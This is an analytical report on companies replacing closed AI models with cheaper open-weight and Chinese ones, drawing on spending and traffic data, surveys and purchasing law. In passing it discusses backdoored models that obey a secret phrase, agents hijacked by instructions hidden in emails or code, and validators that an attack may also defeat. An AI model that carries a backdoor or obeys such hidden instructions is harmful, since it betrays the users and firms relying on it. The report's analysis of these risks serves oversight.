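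The chosen open-weight model fully or partly reproduced 86.7% of the topics that people had accepted from the old system, at 91.5% lower cost per extraction. But the prototype cost only $6.33 a day to run. Even if the whole bill had fallen by 91.5%, the saving would have been about $2,100 a year, and a few days of a developer's time could easily cost more than that. The switch makes financial sense only if usage grows, as the developer expected it to.

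The type of task also affects how often a firm can switch. Uber can quickly score a code reviewer against known bugs, but Lindy needs weeks of retention data to judge an assistant, and another attractive model may come out in that time. Switching could therefore become routine for tasks with clear right answers well before it does for products whose quality depends on users' trust.

Crivello said that DeepSeek took more turns to complete some tasks, and that Lindy was reconsidering it as the default for Teammate, a new product that works inside a customer's Slack and needs a more capable model. Some customers also insist on Sonnet or Opus regardless of benchmark results.

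### A chief executive who wants to ban his own supplier

Crivello also supports a sweeping ban on Chinese models in the United States. He gave The Cognitive Revolution four reasons.

The first is distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs. Crivello estimates that this costs Chinese developers hundreds of millions of dollars at most, while American developers spend billions on the original work. He compares it to copying drugs without paying for the research, which would give us cheap drugs now and no new ones later. His second reason is censorship. When he asked Lindy's own assistant what happened in Tiananmen, it refused to discuss the subject, and he fears that such models could spread propaganda on a huge scale. Third, the models now act as agents, and he doesn't want systems subject to the Chinese Communist Party running parts of the American economy. Finally, he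 wants to protect American AI companies for national security. He accepted that this was his weakest argument after the host, Nathan Labenz, pointed out that those companies were doing fine.

Two of the four reasons would apply even to a Chinese model that behaved perfectly. The other two concern behaviour. On those, Labenz argued that most American companies run Chinese models through American hosts, and that researchers are getting better at finding hidden behaviour inside models. Crivello replied that researchers had not yet solved that problem, and that a model could still contain a backdoor, a secret phrase that would make it obey whoever knew it. Using an American host addresses the worry that a Chinese developer might cut off access, but it doesn't prevent censorship or a backdoor, because those would be in the weights.

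Crivello said he would accept Chinese models if someone retrained them and an American agency certified them, and he suggested an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration. He doubted that companies would do this work themselves. Speaking as a business owner, he questioned whether his users really asked about Tiananmen that often.

His question points to a weakness in evals that better engineering won't fix. Lindy's chief executive had found a fault in the model and considered it serious for the country, but he kept using the model because the fault did his company almost no harm. An eval that measured censorship would only have confirmed what he already knew. He also said he couldn't give up such cheap models while his competitors were free to use them.

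### Savings at AT&T and Pinterest

AT&T gets much of its saving from a router. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*, which summarises an interview in The Information, reports that routing cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, while quality fell by 2%. Gergely describes this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill from moving work to open models, which is a much bigger claim. PYMNTS doesn't explain how AT&T measured quality, and a 2% average decline could mean that every answer got slightly worse or that a few got much worse.

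AT&T has published higher figures for other work. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, its chief data officer, Markus (2026), claims reductions of "as much as 90%", and Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* reports savings of 80–90% in certain applications that moved from closed to open models. These are best cases. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* reports that AT&T's usage grew from about 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day while costs stayed relatively flat. If costs were flat, the average cost per token fell by roughly 82%, although falling prices and better caching could account for some of this.

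AT&T is also moving whole applications. Its executive Mark Austin told Fierce Network that open models are six to ten months behind the frontier, so they should be able to handle anything AT&T built on a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps with small changes to the prompt. Those applications use about a quarter of AT&T's tokens. AT&T found that seven others, mostly classification jobs, didn't need generative AI and could use older, cheaper machine learning.

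Unlike Lindy, AT&T rules out some cheap models regardless of their scores. Tan (2026) reports in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* that the company researches Chinese models but doesn't use them, and works with American ones such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. PYMNTS adds that AT&T is still evaluating the risks of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. A rule based on a developer's nationality is a crude substitute for testing, since an American open-weight model can also be vulnerable to attacks. But AT&T's case does show that a large buyer can save a lot of money with open weights without choosing the cheapest model.

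On a call with investors, Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, said the cost per transaction with open models was less than 8% of the cost with comparable closed ones (*Q2 2026 Transcript*, 2026). Pinterest trains these models further on its own data and uses them in Pinterest Assistant, which answers shoppers' questions. Ready also claimed "superior performance" but gave no metric. Gergely attributes the saving to dropping frontier models, but Ready didn't say that the assistant had ever run on a closed model, so Pinterest may have chosen an open model from the start.

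### What the companies measured

None of the four companies reports a safety measure among the results it used to choose a model.

| Company | What it reports measuring | Safety measure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Uber (code review) | Precision, recall, F1, cost, latency, timeouts, noise | None |
| Lindy | Scores on replayed tasks, online evals, retention, cost | None |
| AT&T | Cost, speed, expected quality, scores on benchmark tasks | None, though it is evaluating the risks of Chinese models |
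| Pinterest | Cost per transaction, unspecified performance | None |

Safety had no visible part in the comparisons the companies chose to publish, but they may still have run safety tests. An engineer writing about costs has little reason to describe the security team's work, and Ready was talking to investors about growth and margins. A company may also not want attackers to know what it tested.

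Some of the measures overlap with safety. Škvorc says a good test should check, among other things, whether a model refrains from sending an email when it shouldn't, and a model that fails this could do real damage. Uber's known bugs may include security flaws, and if they do, recall would partly measure how well uReview protects the company's software. Neither measure would test how the model responds to a deliberate attack.

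Some of these products need such a test much more than others. Lindy's assistant reads emails from strangers and can send its own, so hijacking is an obvious risk. Pinterest Assistant is available to most of the site's American users, and over half of Pinterest's users worldwide are Generation Z, so its refusals matter more. uReview mainly reads code from Uber's own staff and agents, so it is probably the least exposed, though an attacker could still hide instructions in outside code that an engineer copies in.

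Uber and Lindy also describe some protections that don't depend on the choice of model. Uber sends its agents' tool calls through a gateway that checks their credentials and enforces company policy. Lindy has a validator check each action its assistant proposes before the action runs. The main validator is the same model as the assistant, given a checklist of about 10,000 tokens. Simpler validators use ordinary code, for example to confirm that a date falls on the stated weekday. Crivello presents this as a way to make the assistant more reliable. It could also block unsafe actions if the checklist covered them, but an attack that works on the assistant may also work on a validator that runs on the same model.

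### The switches nobody writes about

These four accounts are a poor guide to how often switching works, because companies have more reason to publish a successful switch than a test that led them to keep their old model. Lindy's post doubles as a job advertisement, and Pinterest wants to impress investors. NPR found one company that had decided against cheaper models, Comment.io, a startup making a document editor for programmers and AI agents. Its chief executive said that saving a few dollars wasn't worth spending two or three more weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes.

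Some successful switches also go unreported. NPR found that many companies avoid advertising their use of Chinese models because it is politically sensitive, and Uber didn't answer when NPR asked whether it uses them. Published cases could therefore understate how many firms use Chinese models, even though they make switching look smoother than it is. Spending data are a better guide to the number of firms, and the legal-technology reports from Thomson Reuters and Harvey give more technical detail on retrained models.

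Failures after a switch are the hardest to learn about. We know Kimi K2.5 failed at Lindy only because Škvorc mentioned it while describing a later switch that worked. A company whose new model leaked customers' data would have much stronger reasons to keep quiet, and might not know that the model had caused the leak.

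## Spending and usage data on how far firms have switched

Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays its customers' bills, can see which AI suppliers those customers pay. Its monthly index covers more than 85,000 US businesses. A business counts as an adopter if it paid anything for AI that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

Ramp estimates how many businesses use open-weight models by counting payments to model-serving platforms, which sell access to models from many developers. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 4.5% of businesses that spend on AI paid such a platform in January 2026 and 5.8% did in June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives a share of 6.1% for July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives 6.4% for August.

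The big closed suppliers gained customers over the same months. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026), reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October, while the share paying OpenAI rose from 39.7% to 40.6%. These are shares of all the businesses in Ramp's sample, including those that buy no AI, so they aren't directly comparable with the 6.4%. In August, 3.6% of all businesses paid the platforms and 43.8% paid Anthropic.

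In June, 93.2% of platform users also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI. The median platform user spent $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for AI-spending businesses in general. Ramp concludes that the platforms don't appear to be displacing OpenAI or Anthropic.

That conclusion holds for the number of customers, but not necessarily for the amount of work they give each provider. Lindy still uses Claude Sonnet for some harder jobs, so it would count as an Anthropic customer both before and after its move to DeepSeek. The measure also ignores how much each customer spends. A business that spends $20 a month on Claude counts as much as one that spends $2 million, although Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from this market. A few dozen large firms could therefore move a great deal of work without visibly changing the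 adoption figures.

Ramp calls its measure of open-model use an "imperfect proxy", and it can overcount or undercount. The platforms also sell closed models, so some of their customers may never use an open-weight one. But the measure probably misses firms that run open weights on their own servers or buy them as part of a general cloud bill. It probably also misses firms whose software suppliers have switched models, since those firms still pay only the supplier.

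### Developer traffic on OpenRouter

Chinese models look far more popular on OpenRouter, a gateway that counts the tokens passing through it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, and that six of its nine most-used models were Chinese. Those six alone handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, accounted for almost a third of all traffic. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine, and OpenRouter's total traffic was about a thirtieth as large.

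In a study of OpenRouter's traffic, the venture-capital firm a16z counted more than 5 million developers on the platform. That is far more than the number of companies in any of the other records, and many of these developers are presumably individuals experimenting. Yicai Global points out that the figures exclude model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and models that companies run themselves. Leaving out direct sales probably makes closed models look less popular than they are, because a company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy it from Anthropic or OpenAI and has less need of a gateway. When a16z published its study, OpenRouter was handling just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025.

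Some of the traffic is also short-lived or free. Tencent's Hy4 Flash came fourth in the November ranking, soon after its launch, but in early December OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed its weekly traffic down 65%. A free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, came ninth. A count of Chinese models would leave out open-weight models like this one.

The ranking changes when OpenRouter measures spending. Writing software is the platform's largest spending category. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of spending in that category, followed by the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article for a Chinese state news site.

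Download counts on Hugging Face, where Chinese open models are also very popular, are an even weaker measure of what companies use. A student who downloads a model and deletes it the next day adds one to the count, and so does an inference provider that downloads it once and serves it to thousands of companies. An automated system that fetches a fresh copy whenever it restarts can add hundreds of downloads without any new users. Closed models can't be downloaded, so the counts can show which open models are popular but not whether they are replacing closed ones.

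### Company traffic at Vercel and Databricks

In 2025, companies seemed to be moving away from open models. Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm, reported that the open-source share of enterprise AI workloads had fallen from 19% to 13%. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic, which benefits if customers believe serious companies choose closed models. The finding was still plausible, because two companies with no stake in Anthropic recorded similarly low shares well into 2026.

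Vercel hosts web applications and runs a gateway for them. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel put the share at 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56% for August, and heise online (2026) reported in October that the share had passed 70% for the first time.

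| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of Vercel's tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures imply that the average closed-model token cost about eight times as much as the average open-weight one. These averages reflect the mix of models customers bought, including some very expensive closed ones, so the ratio doesn't mean that an equally good open-weight model costs an eighth as much.

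A small share of customers may account for much of the growth. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, when such models handled 29% of tokens. The growth in July was also uneven across types of work. Among personal assistants, DeepSeek's share of tokens grew within a month to over three times its earlier level, while Google's dropped to less than half of what it had been. Vercel says that most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. This is the closest the traffic data come to showing substitution, and it happened in consumer products.

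The other company is Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large firms. The open-weight share of tokens in its index rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Databricks' customers are much more like the firms in question than OpenRouter's are. But its comparison of open and closed models counts only those it hosts itself, so it leaves out tokens from, for example, a customer using the Databricks gateway to reach a model hosted by OpenAI. The 30.9% figure therefore overstates the open-weight share of these companies' total AI use if they tend to buy closed models elsewhere and open ones from Databricks.

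Large parts of the market are missing from all these records. Lambert (2026), who tracks open models, writes in *How big is the open model economy today?* that he hasn't seen Amazon or Microsoft break down their cloud customers' usage by model type. He also reports that Fireworks, an inference provider, serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers have customised. OpenRouter's total daily traffic in late November was about 30 trillion tokens.

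### Adding a model or replacing one

Much of the disagreement between these sources comes from whether they count firms, tokens or dollars. Suppose a software company spends $1,000 a month on Claude at an average of $1 per million tokens. It then launches a new feature and spends $100 a month running it on an open-weight model at 10 cents per million. Open-weight models now handle half of the company's tokens and receive 9% of its spending. Ramp would count it as a new platform user and a continuing Anthropic customer. All these figures fit the real pattern, even though the company hasn't replaced any of its Claude usage.

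Now suppose that the company moves half of its existing Claude work to the open-weight model instead of launching a new feature. It spends $500 on Claude and $50 on the open-weight model, which again accounts for half of the tokens and 9% of the spending. Only the totals distinguish the two cases, since spending on Claude stayed at $1,000 in the first and halved in the second.

The totals don't show a large move away from closed models, at least among Ramp's customers. In October, their spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, according to Kharazian, while the average price of a token across the index fell 21% in a month. Businesses were probably buying more tokens from both suppliers at lower prices. Some may also have moved work to open-weight models while growth elsewhere offset the loss. Ramp found in July that first-time buyers of AI still chose American developers,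 and that the businesses spending more on open models were existing, advanced users.

### When the cheaper model is closed

A firm that wants to spend less can often do so without leaving its supplier. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best and most expensive model at release, but in its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. The figures come from customers using Ramp's tool for managing token spending. Technology firms are overrepresented among these customers, so Ramp thinks Fable's share among businesses in general was even lower. OpenAI's flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost about half as much and made up 25% of the tokens bought from OpenAI.

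The Fable figures show that most buyers didn't move up to the best model, but not that they moved down to a cheaper one. Ramp provides some evidence of a move down. It reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and that relatively cheap closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, were driving the growth in volume. Open-source and Chinese models did not seem to be behind these trends, according to Ramp. The move wasn't steady, though, since frontier models' share of spending rose slightly in October, to 69.5%.

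Closed developers have also sharply cut prices on their cheaper models. *AI交易裂缝扩大* (许) reports that OpenAI reduced the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra by up to 80% in late July, three days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and cut prices by 90% to match Luna. The timing of OpenAI's cut could be a coincidence, but we would expect both cuts if customers could easily leave.

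These cuts make older price comparisons unreliable, including LightSource's April list, where DeepSeek v3.2 was much cheaper than Claude Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic's 90% cut is relative to Haiku 4.5, the new Haiku is cheaper than DeepSeek v3.2 unless DeepSeek's price was less than a tenth of the old Haiku's. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so this doesn't show which company is cheaper now, but a buyer can't assume that the open-weight model will be cheaper.

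The price advantage of open weights is clearer among stronger models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general ability index, at 60% of the price. A firm that needs nearly the best performance may save a lot by choosing an open-weight model. For simple tasks such as sorting emails, there are cheap open and closed models.

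Whether buyers choose cheap closed models or open-weight ones varies by data source. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 handled about ten times as many tokens as GPT-6 Luna in the thirty days to early December, so developers there clearly haven't treated the two kinds of model as equivalent. Businesses in Ramp's index have mostly saved money by using cheaper closed models. The balance could shift as companies use AI for more kinds of work. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June, and he considers their work a good candidate for cheaper, faster models.

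### Why firms switched

None of these records can show that a task eval caused a switch. A card payment records the supplier, the date and the amount, and a gateway's log also includes the model and the number of tokens. A company that switched to DeepSeek after running 300 test cases would look the same in this data as one that switched after its chief technology officer read about DeepSeek in the news.

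Several causes other than task-specific evals would produce the same figures. Ramp has heard from businesses that set a cheaper model as the default for the whole company, which a finance department can do without testing anything. A price cut can attract new work to a model without anyone comparing it with the model used before. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also lists DeepSeek and a routing platform among the vendors gaining customers fastest on Ramp, and a router may redirect requests according to a rule its maker wrote.

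A better test would follow individual firms through the same event, such as OpenAI's July price cut, and check whether those with an eval harness switched sooner or more often than those without. But the firms with harnesses would probably be heavy AI users with large bills, who have more reason to switch anyway. A researcher would need to compare firms with similar bills and work, and to know what each firm's eval measured.

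## Buyer surveys and purchasing rules

Payment records don't include a firm's reasons for switching models. Surveys could supply them, but published surveys mostly cover which models firms use and rarely cover how firms check a replacement.

### What executives told pollsters

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also surveys large companies about AI every year. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports answers from 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of the companies, 81% were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A firm that already uses three families has done part of the work of switching, but it can use all three for years without moving any job from one to another.

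Over a third of the companies surveyed preferred closed models because of the pace of improvement, a shortage of in-house AI specialists, and data security. Executives also said the total costs of open and closed models were converging. These reasons for staying with closed models are the closest thing in the results to a list of selection criteria, and they don't include a model's resistance to attack or misuse.

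Wang, Kahl and Xu write that switching costs are rising. Their evidence is that many OpenAI customers still run older models, which they adopted early and which work well enough. That could be a sign of high switching costs, or these customers may have little to gain from a newer model. In the survey, 65% of companies also said they preferred established suppliers where possible, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. This result concerns finished applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it doesn't show that firms are loyal to particular models. It is still relevant because a firm that buys a finished application usually leaves the choice of model to the application's maker.

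Andreessen Horowitz discloses in the article that it owns a stake in OpenAI. A contractor screened the executives rather than selecting them at random, and the firm warns that the sample may lean towards advanced users of AI. Even with two random samples of 100, a rise from 68% to 81% would be barely statistically significant. The survey appeared in January 2026, before open-weight models' share of tokens grew quickly at Vercel and Databricks.

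In a Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, 55% said they had switched language models at least once, mainly to cut costs. This suggests that switching is common, but it doesn't show that switching is routine, because a firm that replaced one model in one small tool two years ago would give the same answer as Uber, which repeats its comparisons every few weeks. The result also doesn't separate moves to open-weight models from moves between closed ones.

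In the same poll, 93% said that different models do better at different jobs and that this requires continual evaluation and switching. If the question combined the two claims, an executive who agreed only with the first may still have said yes. Executives may also agree that evaluation is necessary without doing it. Dataiku sells systems in which models are interchangeable, and it uses the result to argue for them. Neither Dataiku nor Andreessen Horowitz published the wording of the questions alongside these results, so it's hard to tell how much the wording influenced the answers.

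The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 515 US business and technology leaders in November and December 2025. Closed models were the most used, ahead of open models, customised models and AI built into other software, but respondents had no clear favourite for 2028. When asked who made decisions about integrating AI infrastructure, 51% said IT leadership and 15% said a governance team. IT leaders are well placed to compare costs and response times, but they may not think to ask how a model responds to a hidden instruction.

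None of the three surveys reports whether firms run safety tests before changing models, and no other published survey appears to include the question. A useful question would have to be narrow, because almost any executive would agree that their firm takes safety seriously. A pollster could ask whether the firm, when it last replaced a model in a live product, tested the new model against instructions hidden in its input.

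On July 31, 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees asked the delivery company DoorDash for a list of every Chinese model it used and all the safety tests it had run on them, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In a public reply that didn't mention tests, a DoorDash spokesperson said the company supports American leadership in AI and wants the benefits to reach more than a few large firms.

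The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reviewed internal evaluation records and other documents from companies. Their findings, published in November, concluded that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is a reasonable worry about any task eval, wherever the model was developed. Press accounts of the findings describe how many models the companies used and for what purposes, but not how the companies tested them.

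### What a purchasing review checks

Before the furniture retailer moves its email sorter to an open-weight model on an American host, its purchasing department may want to review the change. Such a review typically covers where the data goes, the host's security certificates, the licence, indemnity and the model's country of origin.

The question about data is where the emails will be stored and processed, and who can read them. Airbnb, which uses models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can give a good answer because it runs them on servers in the United States. The House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But the answer doesn't show whether a model would give out customers' addresses to anyone who asked by email.

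A security certificate has a similar limit. For a SOC 2 report, one of the most common kinds, an auditor examines a supplier's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how it responds to a breach. A model host's report covers how it handles every model it runs, so it doesn't show whether a particular model behaves well.

The licence determines whether the retailer may use the model commercially and on what terms. Those terms can change between versions, and the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees note that some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Indemnity is a promise by the supplier to cover the customer's losses from certain legal claims. The large closed suppliers commonly offer it to business customers for copyright claims, while standard open-source licences disclaim all liability. Indemnity can indirectly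 affect how the model behaves, since a supplier that has to pay copyright claims has a reason to prevent copying. But a copyright indemnity wouldn't help the retailer if its agent emailed a customer's order history to a stranger.

In March 2026, customers of Cursor, an American coding tool, had no simple way to check the country of origin of its new model, Composer 2. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, launched the model without mentioning that it was built on a Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A purchasing department that relied on the launch announcement would have recorded Composer 2 as American. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* explains that an outside developer found out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a server that displayed each request. The model's label contained an abbreviated form of Kimi's name.

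None of these five items requires anyone to observe what the model does. A careful reviewer can add one that does, such as the model's system card or the results of attacks on the finished agent. If the developer has published no such results, as with GLM-5.2 at its release, the department has to run its own tests, wait for someone else's, or approve the model without test results.

Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that companies will "as always" ignore security and safety to lower their initial costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). AT&T's refusal to use cheap Chinese models is a partial counterexample, but a rule about a model's origin is much easier to apply than a test of the model.

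### When the model changes behind an approved gateway

Suppose the retailer's IT department approved its gateway a year ago, and an engineer now switches the email sorter to a different model. Whether anyone reviews the switch depends on whether the department approved the whole gateway or only particular models on it.

DoorDash seems to approve models individually to some extent. It told the House committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families. But a family can contain many versions, and approving a family doesn't necessarily lead anyone to examine each new version. The 25 include only families on which DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 for computing and serving, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

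That $5,000 threshold was part of DoorDash's answer to Congress, not an approval rule, but it shows why spending is a poor trigger for a review. The retailer in the earlier invented example pays 40 cents per thousand emails to run its open-weight model. At 3,000 emails a day, it would take more than eleven years to spend $5,000, but a stranger could attack the sorter on its first day.

Contracts often require suppliers to tell customers about certain changes, but a change of model is usually not one of them. Under the EU's data-protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to pass it to another company. If the authorisation is general, the supplier must tell the customer about any new or replacement company so that the customer can object. A software supplier that runs Claude through a cloud company and then switches to DeepSeek on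 the same cloud doesn't have to give notice under this rule, because the data stays with the same company. It does have to give notice if it keeps Claude but moves to a different cloud company.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has considered a more direct approach. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 included requirements on change management, the sources of AI, data use and performance standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). A change management rule could require a contractor to announce a new model before using it. The rule would protect the government much better if it also required the contractor to rerun a set of safety tests and report the results.

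No large company appears to have published a rule for when a new model needs fresh approval. Dataiku recommends putting logs, usage controls and other oversight in the shared platform, so that they remain in place when a company changes providers. This is good advice, since a firm that loses its logs with every switch can't investigate an accident. But logs only record what the new model does. Even on the same platform, an earlier finding that the old model resisted hijacking doesn't apply to the new one.

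DoorDash estimated in its answers to Congress that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. A three-week review would add little to the six-month replacement, but it would be most of the delay in a quick switch, so staff would have a strong reason to avoid the review.

### Airbnb, Cursor and the argument for judging by origin

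In July 2026, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton 2026). He named Airbnb's support chatbot, which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and Cursor's coding agent. He was more worried about Cursor because defence contractors use it to write software for the Pentagon. He cited research that he said had found that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users.

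Cotton also warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors, and that auditing them gives only "limited assurances". He asked for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, which would go further than the Pentagon's existing ban on DeepSeek. The Commerce Department didn't respond to a request for comment on the letter, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

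Neither Airbnb nor Anysphere seems to have answered Cotton directly, but Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already responded to the House committees in May. He said that Chinese companies have no access to Airbnb's data and that the company mainly uses a range of open models, some of them American (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*). This addresses the concern about data, but Cotton's letter was about bad code and hidden behaviour.

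In March, Moonshot publicly congratulated the Cursor team and said that Cursor used Kimi through the inference provider Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The statement covered the licence and the host but not security. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately comment when Smalley contacted them about the House findings in November.

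Cotton's point about auditing is the best argument for judging models by origin. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include its secret phrase, so a good test result is weak evidence that no backdoor exists. A buyer can at least sometimes establish the developer's nationality. But Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, said in Lung's article that origin should matter less for a properly licensed open-source model, because the community around it would notice if something were wrong. That argument works better for ordinary software, which programmers can read line by line, than for billions of weights whose purposes nobody fully understands.

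Even so, a firm that left Qwen because of a ban and chose a cheap American model with no safety reporting might end up worse off. Cotton's ban would also apply only to government contractors. It could greatly affect Cursor, but Airbnb could keep its chatbot unless it did government work.

### The law in December 2026

American purchasing rules on AI mostly concern origin and paperwork. The EU AI Act requires some testing, but mostly by developers or for sensitive uses such as hiring.

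| Rule | Who must follow it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 US defence act | The Pentagon and its contractors | Origin |
| GSA's June 2026 data clause (proposed) | Contractors whose language models process government data | Mainly data handling and paperwork |
| US executive order on neutral AI | Federal agencies that buy language models | Behaviour, largely through suppliers' documents |
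| State bans on DeepSeek | State agencies and their staff | Origin |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers, and firms that modify a model heavily | Paperwork |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | Behaviour and paperwork |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Firms that supply or use AI for purposes such as hiring | Behaviour of the whole system, and paperwork |

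Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or buying "covered" AI. Contractors may not use it either, although the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as scientific research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The law firm Freshfields says the ban applies to work on defence and intelligence contracts, and that contractors must investigate who developed and owned their AI.

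Published summaries differ on how many Chinese models the ban covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which a second editor has not yet checked, defines covered AI by reference to DeepSeek and High Flyer and puts other companies in a separate category. Cotton also wrote as if only DeepSeek were already banned. A defence contractor that wanted to run Qwen would therefore need a lawyer to check whether the statute covers it. On either reading, a contractor would need a waiver to use a DeepSeek model even if it could show that the model resisted every known attack, but Section 1532 would let it use an untested American model.

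The 2027 defence act may change the rules. It was still unfinished in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a version the House had passed with one from a Senate committee.

The first draft of GSA's AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. After industry objected, GSA released a heavily revised version in June, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The revision covers only GSA contracts in which a language model will process government data, and PilieroMazza, another law firm, notes an exception for AI embedded in common commercial products.

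Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that where the revised clause does apply, its requirements pass down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even those with no government contract. A small software firm could have to check that a new inference provider accepts the government's terms before switching. The clause is still a proposal and binds nobody until GSA adopts it.

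An executive order from July 2025 does address what models say, by telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Guidance from the White House budget office lets agencies judge this largely from suppliers' documents, such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen, as Lindy's assistant did, might have trouble meeting the standard, but an agent could easily meet it and still give a user's files to a stranger.

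Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and other states have taken similar steps. These three bans don't prevent a private company from running the model.

The House committees want a wider federal ban. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the contract work. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, from which Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi. The committees also recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically, which could give firms some evidence about the models' behaviour if the government published the results soon after each model came out.

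### Changing models under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties. A firm that switches from a closed model to an open-weight one can therefore lose a legal guarantee of information about the model it uses.

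Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The new Chinese licences that require some large users to negotiate may fail this test. If they do, the models' developers would have to provide the full documentation.

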